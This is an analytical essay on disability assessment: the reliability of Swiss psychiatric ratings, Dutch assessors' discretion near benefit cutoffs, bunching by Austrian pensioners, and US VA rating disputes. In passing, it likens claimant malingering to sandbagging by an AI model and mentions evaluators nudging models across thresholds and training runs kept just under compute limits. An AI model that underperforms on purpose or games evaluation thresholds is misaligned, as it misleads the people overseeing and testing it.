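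Neither the psychiatrists nor the claimants could see the other three ratings, and the psychiatrists didn't seem to notice the disagreement. In both studies they put their certainty about their own ratings above 7 out of 10. Claimants gave the process an average of 8.0 out of 10 for fairness in RELY 1 and 9.4 in RELY 2.

### What the extra training changed

The standard error fell by about 5 points between the studies (95% interval 0.6 to 9.7), but the intraclass correlation barely changed because patients also differed less from one another. The variance due to error fell from 603 to 378, and the variance between patients fell almost in proportion, from 457 to 292. If patients in the later study had differed as much as those in RELY 1, the smaller error would have raised the correlation to about 0.55.

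Kunz and colleagues report that the psychiatrists in RELY 2 judged fewer people fully able or fully unable to work. The patients in RELY 2 may have been more alike, although 15 of the 40 came from RELY 1. The training may also partly have taught the psychiatrists to avoid the ends of the scale. Psychiatrists who rated everybody at 60% would agree perfectly, but their ratings would not help an insurer distinguish between claimants. The comparison was also unplanned, and the psychiatrists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

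One improvement is easier to interpret. Consistent differences in strictness between psychiatrists accounted for 24% of the variance in ratings of capacity for the last job in RELY 1, and 7% in RELY 2. For alternative work, though, these differences never explained more than 8%. Nearly half the variance there came from how a particular psychiatrist saw a particular claimant, together with random noise. An insurer therefore couldn't remove much of the error by finding the strict examiners and adjusting their ratings.

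Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, pooled the 280 ratings from both studies to find out where the disagreement began. The pooled standard error for alternative work was 21.5 points. The psychiatrists disagreed first about how limited claimants were, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.26 for the average rating of work-related abilities, and then about what those limitations meant for work. Under the rating rules, a "mild" limitation does not reduce work capacity, yet claimants with an average rating of "mild" received capacities from 5% to 100%. A claimant with a "mild" average can still have one or two severe limitations, although the paper describes that pattern as very rare.

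The ratings were least informative in the middle of the capacity range, where pensions now depend on single percentage points. Psychiatrists gave average limitation scores of 1.02, 1.14 and 1.19, on a scale from 0 to 4, to claimants whose capacity they put at about 60%, 50% and 40%. Scores varied far more within each group than the averages differed between groups.

The 2026 paper attributes the disagreement mainly to insufficient training. Many interviewers hardly asked about work, and the four psychiatrists agreed more closely when the interviewer did ask. More training might therefore help, although the paper calls the outcome uncertain. It also says that psychiatrists may not be experts on jobs. The 2019 paper suggests that doctors should only describe what a patient can do and that labour experts should match this to jobs, as in the Netherlands.

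### The international record

RELY's results are typical for insurance work. Barth, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability*, reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries for the BMJ, a medical journal:

| | Insurance settings | Research settings |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 | 7 |
| Median inter-rater reliability | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Range | −0.10 to 0.86 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
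| Studies with excellent reliability | 2 | 5 |

The lowest insurance result was a kappa and the highest an intraclass correlation, so the medians give only a rough comparison.

Experts in an insurance setting have to consider both what claimants can do and what is legally expected of them. Raters in the research studies left out the legal expectations. This difference could explain much of the gap, but research teams may also have had easier cases or more practised raters. Barth and colleagues found no sign that reliability was lower for subjective or chronic conditions.

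The review found higher reliability when assessors used a standardised instrument (P = 0.006). This raised hopes for structured methods, but the comparison was between studies that also differed in their settings and raters. The RELY studies used a structured method in ordinary Swiss assessments and found reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.44, almost exactly the median for insurance settings. Either the method helps less than the review suggests, or the psychiatrists did not really follow it. The content of the RELY 1 interviews supports the second explanation, but an insurer would still have to rely on busy psychiatrists to follow the method.

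### The old steps and the new schedule

Before 2022, a claimant received a quarter of a full pension from a disability degree of 40%, half from 50%, three quarters from 60% and all of it from 70%. Under the new schedule, the pension still starts at 25% of the full amount at a degree of 40%. It then rises by 2.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of disability, reaching 50% at a degree of 50%. From 50% to 69%, the pension percentage equals the degree, and from 70% the claimant receives a full pension.

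Inclusion Handicap's *Weiterentwicklung der IV* (2022), a guide from the umbrella association of Swiss disability organisations, illustrates the change with a full pension of 2,000 francs a month. This is realistic, since the average full pension in Switzerland was 1,755 francs in December 2025.

| Degree of invalidity | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 500 | 500 |
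| 45% | 500 | 750 |
| 49% | 500 | 950 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 58% | 1,000 | 1,160 |
| 62% | 1,500 | 1,240 |
| 69% | 1,500 | 1,380 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An increase in a person's disability rating from 58% to 62% used to add 500 francs a month to the pension and now adds 80. The smaller increase fits the evidence much better, because examiners can barely distinguish the two levels. Given RELY 2's standard error, if one psychiatrist rates a person whose actual disability is 62% and another rates a person whose actual disability is 58%, the first will give the more severe rating only about 56% of the time.

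Two large steps remain in the schedule the Swiss call "stepless". Reaching 40%, where entitlement begins, is still worth 500 francs. Moving from 69% to 70% used to be worth 500 francs and is now worth 620, because the reform lowered the pension at 69% and left the full pension unchanged. Occupational pensions follow the same schedule, so the amounts at stake are often larger.

### The same rating error under both schedules

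Suppose a claimant's true degree is 58% and one psychiatrist's rating decides the case. Suppose also that a one-point error in work capacity produces a one-point error in the degree, and that errors are normally distributed with RELY 2's standard error of 19.4.

| Measured degree | Chance | Pension before 2022 | Pension since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 40–49% | 16% | 500 | 500 to 950 |
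| 50–59% | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,180 |
| 60–69% | 19% | 1,500 | 1,200 to 1,380 |
| 70% or more | 27% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Under the old steps, the pension would on average be about 620 francs a month too high or too low. Under the new schedule, the average error is about 535 francs, 14% less. Four fifths of the remaining error comes from ratings below 40% or above 70%, where the two schedules pay the same. The graded range is only 30 points wide, so a standard error of 19.4 points often puts a claimant's rating outside it.

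With a standard error of 9 points, which would satisfy most psychiatrists, grading would cut this claimant's average error by 37%, from about 355 francs to 225. Grading therefore helps this claimant more when the ratings are good, and it can't replace better ratings. For a claimant with a true degree of 45%, though, grading slightly raises the average error, from about 560 francs to 575. This fits the earlier result that grading moves errors around without reducing their total.

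The calculation simplifies the real process. In the electrician's case, a point of work capacity changes the degree by only 0.87 points, which would lower the standard error to about 17. The RELY ratings were also one part of assessments by doctors from several disciplines, and officials can question a report before they accept it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any error in the wage comparison.

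The schedule is smooth, but it is also more precise than the ratings that go into it, which move in steps of ten percentage points. Of 279 RELY ratings for alternative work, 54 fell in the group at 50%, compared with 21 at 60% and 24 at 40%, which suggests that psychiatrists tend to favor 50%. For the electrician, a change from 60% to 70% in the doctor's estimate still removes a pension of 900 francs.

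Existing pensions are partly protected because officials change them at a review only if the degree of disability has moved by at least 5 points. But given RELY 2's standard error, two psychiatrists independently rating the same person, whose condition had not changed, would differ by at least 5 points about 85% of the time.

### Why the government wanted a smooth schedule

The government's main argument was about work, not measurement. BSV's *Weiterentwicklung der IV* (2015), a factsheet on the proposal, says that people who earned more could drop to a lower step and lose up to 25% of their total income. The government hoped that the new schedule would make extra work pay, and that regular work would help stabilise the health of people with mental illness. It also called the old system unfair, because people with disability ratings of 58% and 62% received such different pensions.

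The government kept a quarter pension for people with a 40% degree of disability, to avoid a larger jump in benefits at the entry threshold. It considered starting the full pension at either 70% or 80%. At 70%, the reform would cost almost nothing and few people would lose out. The factsheet also notes that there are practically no jobs for people who can earn less than 30% of their former income. At 80%, the incentives would have reached people with more severe disabilities, and the insurance would have saved 95 million francs in 2030.

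sgv (2016), the main association of small and medium-sized businesses, supported a stepless system but wanted the full pension to start at 80%. The cantonal ministers for social affairs, in SODK (2019), accepted the schedule as long as it did not endanger the rest of the reform. Parliament chose 70%.

Some claimants lost money under the new schedule. From the new pensions of 2014, BSV estimated that most of the roughly 3,800 people a year with a degree from 40% to 59% would receive more, while the 1,050 from 60% to 69% would receive less. On a full pension of 2,000 francs a month, the loss is 300 francs at 60% and 120 at 69%. Another 8,800 people at 70% or above, almost two thirds of the total, would see no change. The graded part of the schedule therefore applies to a minority of new pensioners, though the step at 70% matters to many more.

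Under the new schedule, a person's pension could fall when their health worsened, so the transition rules keep the old pension in such cases. Inclusion Handicap describes a man with a degree of 61% and a pension of 1,500 francs under the old steps. His health worsens and his degree rises to 68%, for which the new schedule would pay him 1,360 francs.

### Does extra work now pay?

When the reform took effect, BSV wrote that the threshold effects would disappear and that it would always pay to start work or work more. The schedule does not support so strong a claim. Take a claimant who earned 5,000 francs a month before falling ill, has a full pension rate of 2,000 francs and now earns exactly what the degree implies. Before tax and any occupational pension, the total monthly income is:

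| Degree | Earnings | Total under the old steps | Total under the new schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 69% | 1,550 | 3,050 | 2,930 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| 59% | 2,050 | 3,050 | 3,230 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 49% | 2,550 | 3,050 | 3,500 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 39% | 3,050 | 3,050 | 3,050 |

The reform removed the sudden losses at 60% and 50%, and between 69% and 50% this claimant now keeps 30 of every 50 francs of extra earnings. But a claimant who goes from 70% to 69% loses more than before the reform, and has to raise earnings from 1,500 to 2,500 francs to get back to the old income. Between 50% and 40%, extra work brings in nothing, because the pension falls by 50 francs for every extra 50 francs earned. Someone with higher former earnings would gain from extra work in that range, but an occupational pension weakens the incentive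 to work.

The two remaining steps are hard to avoid if the pension starts at a quarter and becomes a full pension at 70%. A schedule that rose evenly from nothing at 40% to a full pension at 70% would have no steps, but each point would be worth about 67 francs, more than the 50 francs this claimant earns by working a little more. Raising the upper limit to 80%, with the pension percentage matching the degree of disability until then, would shrink the last step from 620 francs to 420, but people between 70% and 79% would receive less.

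### More points to dispute

In its 2015 factsheet, BSV forecast more court cases, because every percentage point would affect the pension. It expected the insurance offices to manage the extra work with their existing staff. The forecast of more cases is plausible, because many more claimants now have something to gain from a small correction, though the gain is far less than a whole step used to be worth. One point is worth 20 francs a month between 50% and 69%, and 50 francs a month between 40% and 50%. Over twenty years, that comes to 4,800 and 12,000 francs respectively.

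A case the Federal Supreme Court decided in July 2024 shows the new kind of dispute. According to the legal database Omnilex, the insurance office had set a man's pension at 54% of a full pension, and a lower court had raised it to 59%. The appellant asked for 57%. Under the old steps, all three figures would have meant half a pension, leaving only the starting date in dispute. On a full pension of 2,000 francs a month, the difference between 57% and 59% is 40 francs.

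The rules that turn work capacity into a degree also matter more now. Without the 10% deduction, the electrician's degree would be 42% instead of 48%. Under the old steps, the pension was 500 francs either way, but under the new schedule it is 600 francs without the deduction and 900 with it.

These rules have changed repeatedly. In 2022 the government allowed only one deduction from the statistical wage, 10% for people whose capacity was 50% or less. According to an explanatory report on admin.ch, critics objected during the consultation that the rules took too little account of the lower wages of people with disabilities. Parliament then demanded a correction, and since 2024 officials have deducted 10% in general and 20% when capacity is below 50%. This puts a hidden step back into the calculation at around half capacity, which is also about where psychiatrists' ratings cluster. For the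 electrician, the larger deduction adds almost 5 points to the degree of disability at that level, worth nearly 100 francs a month.

### What the figures since 2022 can show

BSV's *IV-Statistik 2025* (2026) reports that 26.2% of all pensions were under the new schedule at the end of 2025, including about 95% of those first paid that year. Three quarters of the pensions paid within Switzerland were full pensions.

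The rate of new pensions rose from 3.05 per 1,000 insured people in 2020 to 4.08 in 2025, with a brief dip in 2022. The schedule probably did not cause the rise, since it left the entry point at 40% and BSV does not list it among the main reasons. BSV points to a growing number of applications, especially from people with mental illness, and to court rulings and political decisions that widened entitlement. It says these changes overlap too much to calculate the effect of each. An evaluation of the new rules for setting the degree is still to come.

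No published study appears to isolate the new schedule's effect on disputes or employment. There also seems to be no count of court cases before and after 2022 to test the government's forecast. The July 2024 case shows that people now litigate over a few points, but not that the total number of cases has risen, since some claimants may have stopped fighting over the old steps at 50% and 60%.

The size of a pension can depend on when it begins. Handicap und Recht (2021), from the disability organisation insieme, compares two women with a 44% degree of disability. The one whose pension begins in October 2021 receives 500 francs, and the one whose pension begins in January 2022 receives 700. Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment and compare how often people in each group appeal and how much they work, but any difference could have several causes, because the same reform also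 changed the rules for calculating the degree, expanded counselling and introduced quality checks on medical reports.

A study could also compare pensioners by age. Those who were 55 or older on 1 January 2022 stay on the old steps for good, while those aged 30 to 54 move to the new schedule if their degree changes by at least 5 points. If the steps discouraged work, people just under 55 should have increased their hours more than people just over it. But Swiss courts also require the insurer to help pensioners aged 55 or older return to work before it cuts their pensions. The study would have to separate the two effects, perhaps by checking whether the same gap existed before 2022.

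## Dutch disability insurance: assessors and claimants at the cutoff

Swiss psychiatrists, who often disagree, estimate how much of a normal job a claimant can do. Dutch doctors only list what the claimant can and can't do, and software then looks for real jobs that fit the list. The doctor therefore doesn't have to estimate overall work capacity, but a second official still decides which of the jobs count. Researchers have examined those decisions in about 400,000 applications, many of them close to a cutoff.

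### From a list of limitations to a percentage

Dutch employees can apply for disability insurance after two years of illness, during which their employer keeps paying wages. The public insurance agency, UWV, then rates them. UWV's *Basisinformatie CBBS* (2024), the manual for its staff, sets out the procedure:

1. A doctor fills in a standard list of the claimant's abilities. It covers concentration and memory, dealing with other people, physical surroundings, movements such as lifting, postures such as sitting, and working hours.
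2. Software compares the list and the claimant's education with a database of real jobs. It discards the plainly unsuitable ones and sorts the rest so that those with the highest earnings come first.
3. An occupational assessor goes through the remaining jobs and accepts or rejects each one. The assessor needs at least three occupations with three positions each, whether or not any are vacant. If there are too few, the claimant counts as fully disabled.
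4. The software takes the median wage of the three best-paying occupations and compares it with the claimant's earlier pay.

The result also depends on hours, for which the calculation uses the lowest figure among the three jobs:

degree of disability = 1 − (possible wage × possible hours) ÷ (earlier wage × earlier hours)

Benefits begin at a degree of 35% and rise in steps, as Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues, in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, describe:

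| Degree of disability | Benefit as a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|
| Below 35% | 0 |
| 35–44% | 28% |
| 45–54% | 35% |
| 55–64% | 42% |
| 65–79% | 51% |
| 80% or more | 70%, up to a maximum |

The cutoffs at 35% and 80% matter most. Crossing the 35% cutoff adds 28% of earlier pay and crossing the 80% cutoff adds 19%, while each step in between adds 7 to 9%.

### A difference of fifty cents an hour

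Take a claimant who earned 25 euros an hour for 36 hours a week. The assessor accepts three jobs with the same hours, which pay 17.40, 16.50 and 16.00 euros. The median is 16.50 euros, so the degree of disability is

(25 − 16.50) ÷ 25 = 34%

and the claimant gets nothing. The next job on the list pays 15.60 euros. If the assessor decides that the best-paid job is unsuitable after all, the three jobs pay 16.50, 16.00 and 15.60 euros, and the degree becomes

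(25 − 16) ÷ 25 = 36%

The claimant now receives 28% of earlier pay, or about 1,090 euros a month. Rejecting the job at 16.50 euros would have had the same effect, while rejecting the one at 16.00 would have changed nothing. The assessor can see how each rejection changes the percentage before making the final selection.

A claimant with the same health and the same three original jobs who used to earn 18 euros an hour has a degree of only 8%. For this claimant to reach 35% on wages alone, the median wage of those jobs would have to fall to 11.70 euros, which is below the Dutch minimum wage. Low-paid people therefore qualify mainly when illness limits their hours or the assessor can't find three suitable occupations. Because the scheme is meant to insure lost earnings, a low-paid claimant usually has to be more impaired than a well-paid one to get the same benefit.

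Because jobs differ in hours, a single decision about whether a job is suitable can greatly change the degree of disability. In an example from the UWV manual, a claimant earned 20 euros an hour for 40 hours a week. One occupation contains a job at 30 euros an hour for 30 hours a week and another at 20 euros for 20 hours. If both jobs are suitable, the degree based on that occupation is about 6%. If only the second is suitable, it is 50%.

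### Wages drop where benefits begin

Garcia-Gomez and colleagues studied applications from January 2006 to July 2017 for which an assessor had calculated a degree of disability. About 59% of the applicants were rated below 35%, and 21% were rated 80% or higher.

The average earlier wage drops at the first three cutoffs, although it should rise smoothly through them because a higher earlier wage raises the degree of disability. Applicants just above 35% had earned 1.37 euros an hour, or 7%, less than those just below. The drops at 45% and 55% were 1.64 and 2.20 euros, and those at 65% and 80% were not statistically significant. People just above 35% also had 14% more functional limitations than people just below.

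The formula might produce such jumps, so the researchers ran the same test at 66 percentages where the benefit doesn't change. Three of these showed a significant jump in wages, about as many as expected by chance, compared with three of the five real cutoffs.

Bunching is a pile-up of cases on one side of a cutoff, often with a gap on the other. Among the best-paid third of applicants, too many had degrees just below 35%, 45% and 55%, and too few just above. Random measurement error can't cause this, because it moves cases in both directions and smooths out the distribution. Someone must have been responding to the cutoff, and it was probably not the claimants, who would rather have been just above it.

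### Separating the assessor from the claimant

A claimant can influence the degree of disability by describing symptoms to the doctor, and an assessor can influence it later by rejecting jobs. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues could separate the two effects because UWV's records include both the jobs initially selected and those the assessor excluded. They recalculated each degree as if the assessor had excluded no jobs. What the claimant told the doctor affects the actual and recalculated degrees equally, so the difference between them comes from the assessor's decisions. The claimant can still affect those decisions in the interview with the assessor, for example by explaining why a job would be unsuitable.

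For applicants who ended up between 35% and 40%, the results were:

| | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Best-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor's rejections raised the degree | 46.2% | 37.7% | 32.5% |
| Average increase, where there was one | 7.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Would otherwise have been below 35% | 25.0% | 7.6% | 4.6% |

At the other four cutoffs, 20 to 28% of the lowest-paid applicants just above the line would have fallen below it if no job had been rejected, compared with 5 to 10% of the best-paid.

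These figures could exaggerate the difference because they start from people who finished above a cutoff. If few low-paid applicants finish above one without help, those who had help will make up a large share of the low-paid applicants who do. But the study also covered everyone who would have finished up to five points below a cutoff had there been no rejections, and assessors raised the degree most for the lowest-paid in that group too.

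### Which assessor the claimant gets

Discretion helps low-paid applicants on average, but it makes their results depend more on who assesses them. The researchers estimated each assessor's leniency separately for low-, middle- and high-wage applicants, after adjusting for health, education, region and other differences. About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with another. An agency that applied a single correction for each assessor's strictness would therefore make some ratings worse.

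The study then predicted what would happen if each applicant were randomly assigned to another assessor. Low-paid people with a partial benefit would have a 7% chance of losing it, and those with a full benefit would have a 7% chance of dropping to a partial one. The best-paid applicants whom UWV had turned down would have a 13% chance of getting a partial benefit, while the chance for low-paid applicants it had turned down would be negligible.

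Garcia-Gomez and colleagues infer that assessors had already used every opportunity to help the low-paid applicants they rejected. A simpler explanation may be that few low-paid applicants were near the cutoff. Judging by the study's sample sizes, only about a quarter of them had a degree of disability between 0 and 100%, compared with roughly three fifths of the best-paid. Most low-paid applicants were therefore rated either fully disabled or not disabled, and a slightly more lenient assessor would not have changed that.

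These percentages also leave out much of the possible disagreement. They cover only consistent differences between assessors, not an assessor's day-to-day variation or disagreement between the doctors who fill in the lists.

### Correcting the software or favouring the low-paid

The pattern does not prove that assessors bend the rules. The software cannot match jobs on mental capacity or social skills, so UWV expects assessors to reject unsuitable matches that the software proposes. Near a cutoff, low-paid applicants have more limitations than better-paid applicants with the same degree of disability, so more of their matches may be unsuitable. The researchers showed early findings to some assessors, who said that they do review such cases more often and that this makes the system fairer. These conversations were informal, and the assessors were not a random sample.

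The Dutch trade unions FNV, CNV and VCP also think the software makes mistakes. In *Hardheden in de WIA* (2023), they object that a few jobs determine the percentage and that the selected jobs often don't suit the claimant. The unions represent claimants, but the worked example supports their first objection.

Some of the evidence fits error correction less well. The software is known to handle mental limitations poorly, yet low-paid applicants are less likely than others to have a psychiatric diagnosis. The wage differences in rejected matches also remain after adjustment for diagnosis, number of limitations and education. Some assessors may think it unfair that low-paid people must be sicker to qualify. The study cannot distinguish this motive from the wish to correct mistakes.

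Even if every rejection was justified, assessors who check most carefully when a low-paid person is near a cutoff will leave similar errors in other people's files. UWV could test for this by asking a second assessor to review the same matches without seeing the earlier wage or the resulting percentage. AI developers could likewise hide the total from the evaluators who decide which test runs to discard, because an evaluator who can see it knows which decisions would move the model across a threshold.

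### Exaggeration and the tests for it

Comparing job matches cannot detect a claimant who misled the doctor, because the false answers affect both calculations. Symptom exaggeration means reporting worse symptoms than one has, or doing worse on a test than one could. When people do this deliberately for an outside gain, such as a pension, psychologists call it malingering. Sandbagging by an AI model is similar.

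Psychologists use validity tests to look for exaggeration. Some are questionnaires about symptoms that real patients rarely have. Others are tasks that look difficult but that most people with genuine impairments can do. In a common design, the claimant sees 50 pictures and then picks each one out of a pair. Someone who guesses every time will get about 25 right, and has less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or fewer. Such a low score suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. Most people who fail score above 17 but below a cutoff based on how genuine patients perform, so the test has borderline cases too.

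Estimates of how many people fail vary widely. *Base Rates of Invalid Test Performance Across Clinical Non-forensic Contexts and Settings* (Martin and Schroeder, 2020) reports a survey of neuropsychologists, whose median estimate was that 15% of ordinary clinical patients produce invalid results. Estimates for patients with an outside incentive were 25 to 40%. These are practitioners' impressions and may not apply to Dutch claimants.

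The meaning of a failed test is also in dispute. *Performance validity test failure in clinical populations* (McWhirter, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 69 studies of patients with no known incentive to do badly. Failure was common in every clinical group, and the rate exceeded 25% for some groups and tests, so failing a test is not proof of faking. But some of these patients had dementia or an intellectual disability, which can make even an easy task hard, so their results don't show how often claimants without these conditions fail without faking.

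Suppose 200 of 1,000 claimants exaggerate, and a test catches 60% of them but also fails 10% of the honest claimants. It fails 120 people who exaggerate and 80 who don't. The failure rate matches the rate of exaggeration, at 20%, but two fifths of those who failed were honest, and 80 people who exaggerated passed. If the errors of two such tests were independent, requiring claimants to fail both would reduce false accusations to 8 but catch only 72 of the 200 who exaggerate. People who exaggerate may also be disabled, so even a correct finding of exaggeration doesn't show what they can do.

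Other claimants under-report their symptoms because they are ashamed, hope to keep working or don't recognise how ill they are. The Dutch list has an item for a person's insight into their own abilities, which gives the doctor a reason to look for under-reporting. Tests for exaggeration will not detect it, and a claimant who plays down a limitation can be rated below the 35% cutoff.

In the Dutch system, exaggeration is more likely to raise ratings generally than to place people just above a cutoff. A claimant who overstates back pain can't easily know which jobs the software will remove or what the next ones pay. The unions reasonably call the system incomprehensible, but its complexity also makes it hard for claimants to aim for a cutoff.

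### When actual earnings set the percentage

Claimants who work can aim for the cutoff more precisely. Since 1 July 2024, UWV has rated them on their actual earnings, without theoretical job matching, according to UWV's *Handreiking praktisch beoordelen* (2024). The government planned to keep the rule for three years to shorten waiting times. Before the change, UWV calculated the degree of disability both ways and used the lower result.

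Suppose the claimant who earned 25 euros an hour for 36 hours a week now works 24 hours at the same wage. The loss is 33%, so the claimant gets no benefit. At 23 hours, the loss is 36%. The claimant gives up 25 euros a week in wages and, under the benefit steps above, gains 252 euros a week in benefit.

In its draft explanatory note (*Nota van Toelichting*), the government acknowledged that people might deliberately work fewer hours or accept lower pay, and it added 10% to the estimated cost of the benefits concerned. Two checks limit this risk. UWV first reviews whether the employee and employer have done enough to get the employee back to work, and it still does the theoretical job matching when actual earnings imply a degree of disability of 80% or more. The second check partly protects a separate benefit for full and permanent disability, which the cabinet intends to close to new claimants,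 according to a letter from the minister, Aartsen (2026).

The government did not extend the rule to a sickness benefit that depends only on whether the loss exceeds 35%. It feared that people would take a small or temporary job to keep the benefit. Former employers have the opposite interest because an award can raise their insurance premiums, and the law lets them contest the award.

### Austrian pensioners just below the limit

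Austria has a similar incentive and better evidence of how people respond to it. *Financial Incentives and Earnings of Disability Insurance Recipients* (Ruh and Staubli, 2018) studied a limit on how much disability pension recipients can earn. In 2012 the limit was 439 euros a month. Recipients who earned one euro more could lose up to half of their pension for that month, and also owed social security contributions of 18% on all their earnings. On average, crossing the limit cost about 125 euros, or 10% of monthly income after tax.

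Ruh and Staubli used monthly records for people who began receiving pensions between 2001 and 2012, before they turned 57. They counted the people in each 8-euro band of earnings, fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the limit, and compared the curve with the actual counts near the limit. Only about 15% of recipients worked, but more than a quarter of those who did earned just below the limit. This cluster moved as the limit rose from year to year. About 60% of those in the cluster soon after their pension began were still in it five years later. Ruh and Staubli estimate that without the limit, people in the cluster would earn an average of 196 euros more a month.

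The pile-up below the limit is large because the penalty for crossing it is large, even though recipients' underlying response to financial incentives is small. Ruh and Staubli estimate an elasticity of 0.27, which means that if people could keep 10% more of each extra euro, they would earn about 2.7% more. Suppose a recipient loses 125 euros on crossing the limit and then keeps 52 cents of each further euro, after contributions and cuts to the pension. This person has to earn about 240 euros above the limit to get back to the same income, so even someone who cares little about small changes in pay has a good reason to stay below it.

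Employers probably caused only a small part of the pile-up by offering jobs that paid just under the limit. Ruh and Staubli looked at recipients who already earned more than the limit in one job, and so gained nothing by keeping the pay from a second job below it. They found very little bunching just under the limit in the pay from those second jobs.

The limit also discourages some people from working at all. In 1993 Austria lifted its earnings restrictions during the first six months of a pension for people who had joined the programme before age 55. The share in work rose by about 6.5 percentage points, from a very low level. Ruh and Staubli still expect a looser limit to increase public spending, because more people would apply for pensions. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, this conclusion depends partly on Austrian conditions and could change with a younger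 group of recipients or a higher initial limit.

Bunching is good evidence that a cutoff affects behaviour, but it doesn't show who is responding or whether they are doing anything wrong. The Austrian recipients who bunched at the cutoff deceived nobody by working less, and in the Netherlands the assessors' decisions are the more likely cause. Bunching is also hard to detect without many cases. A regulator could look for AI training runs just below 10^26 operations, but there are so few large models that a handful of runs there could easily be a coincidence. Developers' planning documents would be better evidence.

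## US veterans' ratings: impairment with or without medication

Since 2012, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the court that reviews its decisions have disagreed about whether to rate a veteran's impairment with or without medication. If painkillers make a veteran's back less painful and easier to bend, the VA wants to rate the back as it is with the painkillers, but the court usually requires a rating of the back as it would be without them. Swiss psychiatrists and Dutch assessors often disagree about a claimant too, but they know what they are supposed to estimate.

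### Written criteria for each rating

The VA pays compensation for injuries and diseases that military service caused or made worse. It rates each condition from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The percentages are meant to reflect the average loss of earning capacity that a condition causes in civilian jobs, so unlike Swiss and Dutch ratings, they don't depend on what the claimant used to earn. A veteran with a 0% rating has a recognised condition but normally receives no compensation for it.

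Each condition has a diagnostic code, a numbered entry in the VA's schedule with written criteria for the ratings available. The criteria for high blood pressure, which Lance (2016), in *McCarroll v. McDonald*, sets out, are among the more precise:

| Rating | Diastolic pressure | Or systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 or more | 160 or more |
| 20% | 110 or more | 200 or more |
| 40% | 120 or more | – |
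| 60% | 130 or more | – |

The readings have to be "predominantly" at that level. Billy McCarroll, the veteran in the case, pointed to six readings from before he took medication. One had a diastolic pressure of exactly 100 and the others were lower, which was not enough for a 10% rating. A veteran can also get 10% for a history of diastolic pressure predominantly at 100 or more if they now need continuous medication.

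Other codes leave more to judgement. In 2012, the code used for irritable bowel syndrome gave a 10% rating for "frequent" episodes of bowel disturbance with abdominal distress. It gave 30% for diarrhoea, or alternating diarrhoea and constipation, with "more or less constant" distress. There was no 20% rating. If a case falls between two ratings, the VA assigns the higher one only if the veteran's condition is closer to it.

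### Combining conditions

The VA doesn't add the ratings of a veteran who has several conditions. It applies each further rating to the capacity that the earlier ones leave. In the regulation's own example, which FindLaw reproduces, a 60% disability leaves 40% of a person's efficiency. A second disability of 30% takes away 30% of that remainder, or 12 points, so the person is 72% disabled. With the two ratings written as fractions *a* and *b*:

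combined value = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The VA then rounds the result to the nearest ten, and rounds values ending in 5 up. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) gives the example of ratings of 50 and 30, which combine to 65 and become 70.

| Separate ratings | Combined value | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 64 | 60 |
| 50 and 30 | 65 | 70 |
| 60 and 30 | 72 | 70 |
| 90 and 40 | 94 | 90 |
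| 90 and 50 | 95 | 100 |

The first two veterans' combined values differ by one point, but rounding makes their final ratings differ by ten. If each develops another condition rated at 10%, the first veteran's combined value rises from 64 to 68, which raises the final rating from 60 to 70. The second veteran's combined value rises from 65 to 69, and the final rating stays at 70. A veteran already at 90% would stay there even with a new condition rated at 40%.

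Other benefits add larger cliffs. In *Putting Veterans First* (2025), the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), a veterans' organisation, complains that veterans need a 50% disability rating to collect both military retirement pay and disability pay. The VFW blames such rules for bad behaviour in the system.

### When the criteria don't mention medication

David Jones, a former Marine with irritable bowel syndrome, sought an increase in his 10% disability rating. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals within the VA, refused in 2011, partly because antacids gave him some relief. In *Jones v. Shinseki* (2012), the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims set that decision aside. Judge Lance reasoned that because the criteria for fibromyalgia and asthma mention medication, the VA must have deliberately left it out of the criteria for bowel disorders. He concluded that the Board had added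 a criterion by considering the relief from antacids.

Lance limited the ruling. The court could not decide whether the VA *should* consider the effects of medication, and the Secretary of Veterans Affairs was free to adopt a general regulation on this.

Four years later, the eight judges who heard McCarroll's case split three ways over the same readings and criteria. The majority held that the blood pressure code takes medication into account because one of the ways to qualify for a 10% rating mentions it. The VA could therefore rate his blood pressure as it was with treatment. Two judges dissented because the other ways to qualify for 10% don't mention medication. Another two agreed with the result but wanted to overturn *Jones*.

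In 2023 the court held that the diabetes code also takes medication into account, because it mentions insulin. After these cases, the VA was supposed to rate diabetes and high blood pressure as treated, and irritable bowel syndrome as if untreated. A veteran with all three would have ratings based on two definitions of disability, and the VA would combine those ratings with a formula that treats them as the same quantity.

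### *Ingram v. Collins*

Carlton Ingram, an Army veteran, had a 20% rating for his back and 10% for his left ankle. He had taken medication ranging from over-the-counter painkillers to opioids. The VA had given him four rounds of examinations since 2012, and the Board or the court had sent his case back three times.

Much of the case was an ordinary dispute about how far Ingram could bend. An examiner recorded in 2012 that he could bend forward 90 degrees, but Ingram testified that he could not bend all the way over. Treatment records from 2014 showed far less movement. The VA conceded that the Board should have considered records of 30 degrees or less, which could support a higher rating.

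The parties still disagreed about medication. The first of the VA's two arguments was that the criteria for backs and ankles don't mention medication, so considering how Ingram would be without it would add an outside factor. In *Ingram v. Collins* (2025), Judge Bartley replied that the medicated state was the outside factor. The court had already rejected the VA's reading in at least ten other decisions since 2022. Precedent supported Bartley, but the wording alone doesn't settle the question, because criteria that only describe how far a back bends could apply with or without medication.

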